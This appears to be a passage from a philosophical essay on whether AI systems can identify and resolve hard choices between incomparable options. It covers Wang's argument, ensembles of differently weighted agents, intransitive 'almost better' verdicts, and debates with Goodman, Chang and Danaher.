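Wang's argument applies less obviously to language models, because they can give the fourth verdict, which no weighted sum can output. A model can reply, for example, that two careers are on a par. Training still uses scalarisation, but the single number scores the reply, not the careers, so a model can learn to give that answer. Whether current models give it in the right cases is an empirical question, and the results of the kidney experiments were not encouraging.

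An agent built on a language model could also describe a choice as hard but still act on a fixed ranking, so an engineer would have to check its decisions as well as its explanations. If the agent calls the two liver policies incomparable but always recommends the one that prevents more deaths, its explanation does not describe how it chooses.

*Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* begins with the optimism of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that language models could learn to model the world well from incomplete and partly wrong data. Such optimism assumes that truths fit together systematically, so a model can use what it has learned to correct errors and fill gaps. The paper argues that where truth is less systematic, as it may be when values conflict, people can rely less on language models to deliberate for them.

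This is a good reason not to expect a model to deduce the answer to a hard choice from everything else it knows, but a weaker reason to think it can't recognise that a choice is hard. Human writing often describes people torn between careers or duties, and a model could learn from it which conflicts tend to leave people undecided without learning how to settle any of them.

### An ensemble of agents

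Wang evaluates two technical remedies for the identification problem and recommends an ensemble as the more promising. An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs a program combines. In outline, one that looks for hard choices would work like this:

1. People set the range of acceptable weights on the objectives.
2. Engineers build several agents, each of which uses a different weight from that range.
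3. Each agent ranks the options.
4. If every agent ranks one option above another, the program reports that it is better. If every agent scores them the same, it reports that they are equally good.
5. If the agents' rankings conflict, it reports a hard choice.

The philosophical model behind such a scheme comes from Hájek and Rabinowicz's *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (2021). They build on Rabinowicz's account of permissible preferences and compare the permissible rankings to jurors, who must all agree before one option counts as better than another.

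Robust optimisation also uses the whole range, but it chooses the option whose worst score is highest. In the hiring example, A's worst total is 5.80 and B's is 6.05, so robust optimisation selects B. If A's productivity rose from 8.5 to 8.6, A's worst total would overtake B's and the program would switch to A, although the employer would still find the choice hard. Robust optimisation is a cautious way to act when the weight is in doubt, but like scalarisation it always produces a winner or a tie.

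The ensemble's verdicts depend on the range of weights chosen in the first step. A and B tie at a weight of 0.571, so agents with weights of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 would all choose B, and the program would miss the hard choice. If the range ran from 0 to 1, the program would classify the choice between E and F as hard, as a Pareto method does.

Hájek and Rabinowicz give some permissible rankings more weight than others, and they infer the weights from value judgements that people already accept. An engineer could infer the range in a similar way. Suppose the employer says that A and B are unranked, that A+ and B are too, and that E is better than F. The first two judgements require the range to start below 0.556 and end above 0.571. The third requires it to start above 0.143. These limits still allow very different ranges, so the employer would have to judge more pairs and trust that the range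 that fits those pairs also suits candidates she hasn't seen.

The agents should report complete rankings, not only their favourites. Take a third candidate, M, who scores (6.5, 5.9). M has a higher total than A when the weight on productivity is below about 0.56, and a higher total than B when it is above about 0.58, so M is unranked against both. A program that collected only the agents' favourites would omit M, because no acceptable weight makes M the best candidate. For the same reason, it is debatable whether omitting M is a loss, but the employer ought to know that neither rival is better than M.

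### How much agreement to require

Unanimity is a strict standard, and a designer with a thousand agents may want to ignore one or two dissenters. Hájek and Rabinowicz develop a theory of this idea, in which incommensurability comes in degrees. For example, Einstein and Bach are hard to compare for genius, Einstein and Schumann less so, and Einstein was plainly a greater genius than Salieri. Hájek and Rabinowicz call one option "almost better" than another if nearly all permissible rankings put it higher.

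This is useful information for a person but dangerous as a rule for a machine, because "almost better" is not transitive. Their example uses three rankings of four populations. Three agents can produce the same three rankings for four job candidates scored on three criteria. Each agent gives one criterion a weight of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each.

| Candidate | Scores | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
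|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 3, 4 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Q | 3, 4, 1 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| R | 4, 1, 2 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| S | 1, 2, 3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Two of the three agents rank Q above P, two rank R above Q, and two rank S above R. A program that requires two-thirds agreement would therefore replace P with Q, Q with R and R with S, even though all three agents rank S below P and S is worse than P on every criterion. With more candidates and more agents, the same thing can happen even if the program requires 90% or 99% agreement.

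The cycle can occur only with three or more criteria. With two, the agents differ in only one number, the weight, and any majority includes the agent with the middle weight. That agent's ranking has no cycles, so the majority's verdicts have none either. A designer who tested the looser rule on only two criteria would therefore not discover the problem.

Disagreement about facts can also look like a hard choice. Suppose one agent forecasts that small circles will prevent 70 deaths and another forecasts 50. At the same exchange rate of 5, the first scores small circles at 80 and the second at 60, while both score large ones at 70. Better data could settle this disagreement. To separate conflicts over weights from conflicts over forecasts, engineers could give every agent the same forecast and vary the weights, then fix the weights and vary the forecast. Only disagreement caused by the weights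 suggests a hard choice.

Even then, the program can't show why the weights conflict, and Hájek and Rabinowicz acknowledge that a vagueness theorist could use their model too. They prefer their own reading because they analyse value in terms of the preferences people ought to have.

### Changing one's own objectives

An ensemble that has found a hard choice still has to act if no one is available to decide. It could pick at random, but Wang distinguishes this from resolving the choice. People can resolve a hard choice by deliberating and changing their goals. He says no known technique allows a machine to do this, because machine-learning agents can't change their goals autonomously.

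A programmer could easily add a rule that makes the software draw a weight at random whenever it encounters a hard choice, and keep that weight from then on. If it drew 0.6, it would choose A over B and go on favouring productivity, much as a committee would if it had committed to productivity. But there would be no more reason for this policy than for the opposite one. A rule that always moved the weight towards productivity might have a good reason behind it, but the reason would be the programmer's. Wang's claim therefore depends on what makes a change of objective autonomous. Human beings don't provide a simple standard for this, because their commitments also have causes, including upbringing and temperament.

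Agents built on language models make the line harder to draw. Such an agent might set out the case for each liver policy, conclude that equality between regions should come first, save this conclusion in its notes and follow it in later decisions. One could say that it changed its goals, or that it applied more general goals acquired in training. If the first description is right, Wang's claim about known techniques may already be out of date, although his argument about identification would be unaffected.

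Accountability is one reason to want machines that can resolve hard choices. A patient who misses out on a liver because of a policy change is owed an explanation, and a random draw is a poor one. An agent that had changed its objective after deliberating could at least give its reasons. But someone would still be accountable for letting it deliberate, and the patient might reasonably want an explanation from that person too.

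In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome, whereas most writers try to close them or explain them away. A responsibility gap occurs when an autonomous machine causes an outcome for which no one is properly responsible. If Danaher is right about choices in which every option leaves some wrong, sparing a doctor that responsibility could be a reason to let a machine decide. It would not be a reason to let the machine rewrite its objectives, since a machine that picked at random would spare her just as well.

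The main drawback of granting this power is reduced safety. People can test an agent's objectives before they put it to work, but an agent that rewrites them may later act on objectives that nobody has tested. Designers could reduce the risk by letting the agent adjust its weights only within the range that people have approved. It could then favour A or B, but never rank F above E or A above A+.

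Even with this limit, an agent that committed first to teamwork and later to productivity could end up with a worse option by replacing A+ with B and then B with A. It would therefore also need a log of rejected options, as in Thornley's reply to the money pump.

The number of copies also matters. If a hundred hospitals run the same agent and each copy changes its own objectives, similar patients will receive different treatment depending on where they live, the kind of inequality the American policy tried to reduce. If all the copies share one set of objectives, one machine's deliberation in one case becomes policy for the whole country.

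### Disagreements with Goodman and Chang

Wang and Goodman agree that present machines can't resolve hard choices but disagree about why. Goodman's argument relies on the claim that machine learning must reduce every goal to a single number. Pareto optimisation instead compares options on each objective separately. Wang's argument also covers Pareto optimisation, so it applies to more systems. Goodman could answer that finding a Pareto front doesn't settle which option to take, and that any rule for picking one from the front will need a number. The ensemble is harder for him to dismiss, because it detects hard choices using only weighted sums.

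Goodman has another reply that does not require denying that machines can recognise hard choices. He separates intelligence from agency. A system may be intelligent if it adapts to its surroundings with limited knowledge and resources, but a rational agent facing a hard choice must also generate reasons. An ensemble that reports conflicting rankings has not generated any reasons. The two philosophers nearly agree on this point and differ mostly over the future. Goodman thinks machines should not resolve some hard choices even if they could. Wang also concludes that human agency is distinctive, but he urges researchers to rethink machine autonomy and develop methods that address the gap.

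Wang's main complaint is that Chang criticises AI design without offering engineers a constructive proposal. Chang could reply that her Parity Model gives a machine something to do when it finds a hard choice. The complaint is still partly fair, because she has not published a method for finding hard choices. An ensemble could find them in her design, so the two proposals are compatible.

Wang also doubts that it is always wrong to pick arbitrarily in a hard choice. Chang can agree in many cases, since she objects only to picks based solely on how the options relate to each other. But if an arbitrary pick is often good enough, the resolution problem in Wang's own paper is serious only where people need something that a pick can't give them, such as a reason to offer those who lose out.

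Another disagreement is about what resolving a hard choice involves. For Wang, an agent resolves one by changing its objectives. This fits a hospital that decides to care more about regional equality, but not a commitment to one person, such as Harry in Chang's example, because making that commitment doesn't change one's general aims.
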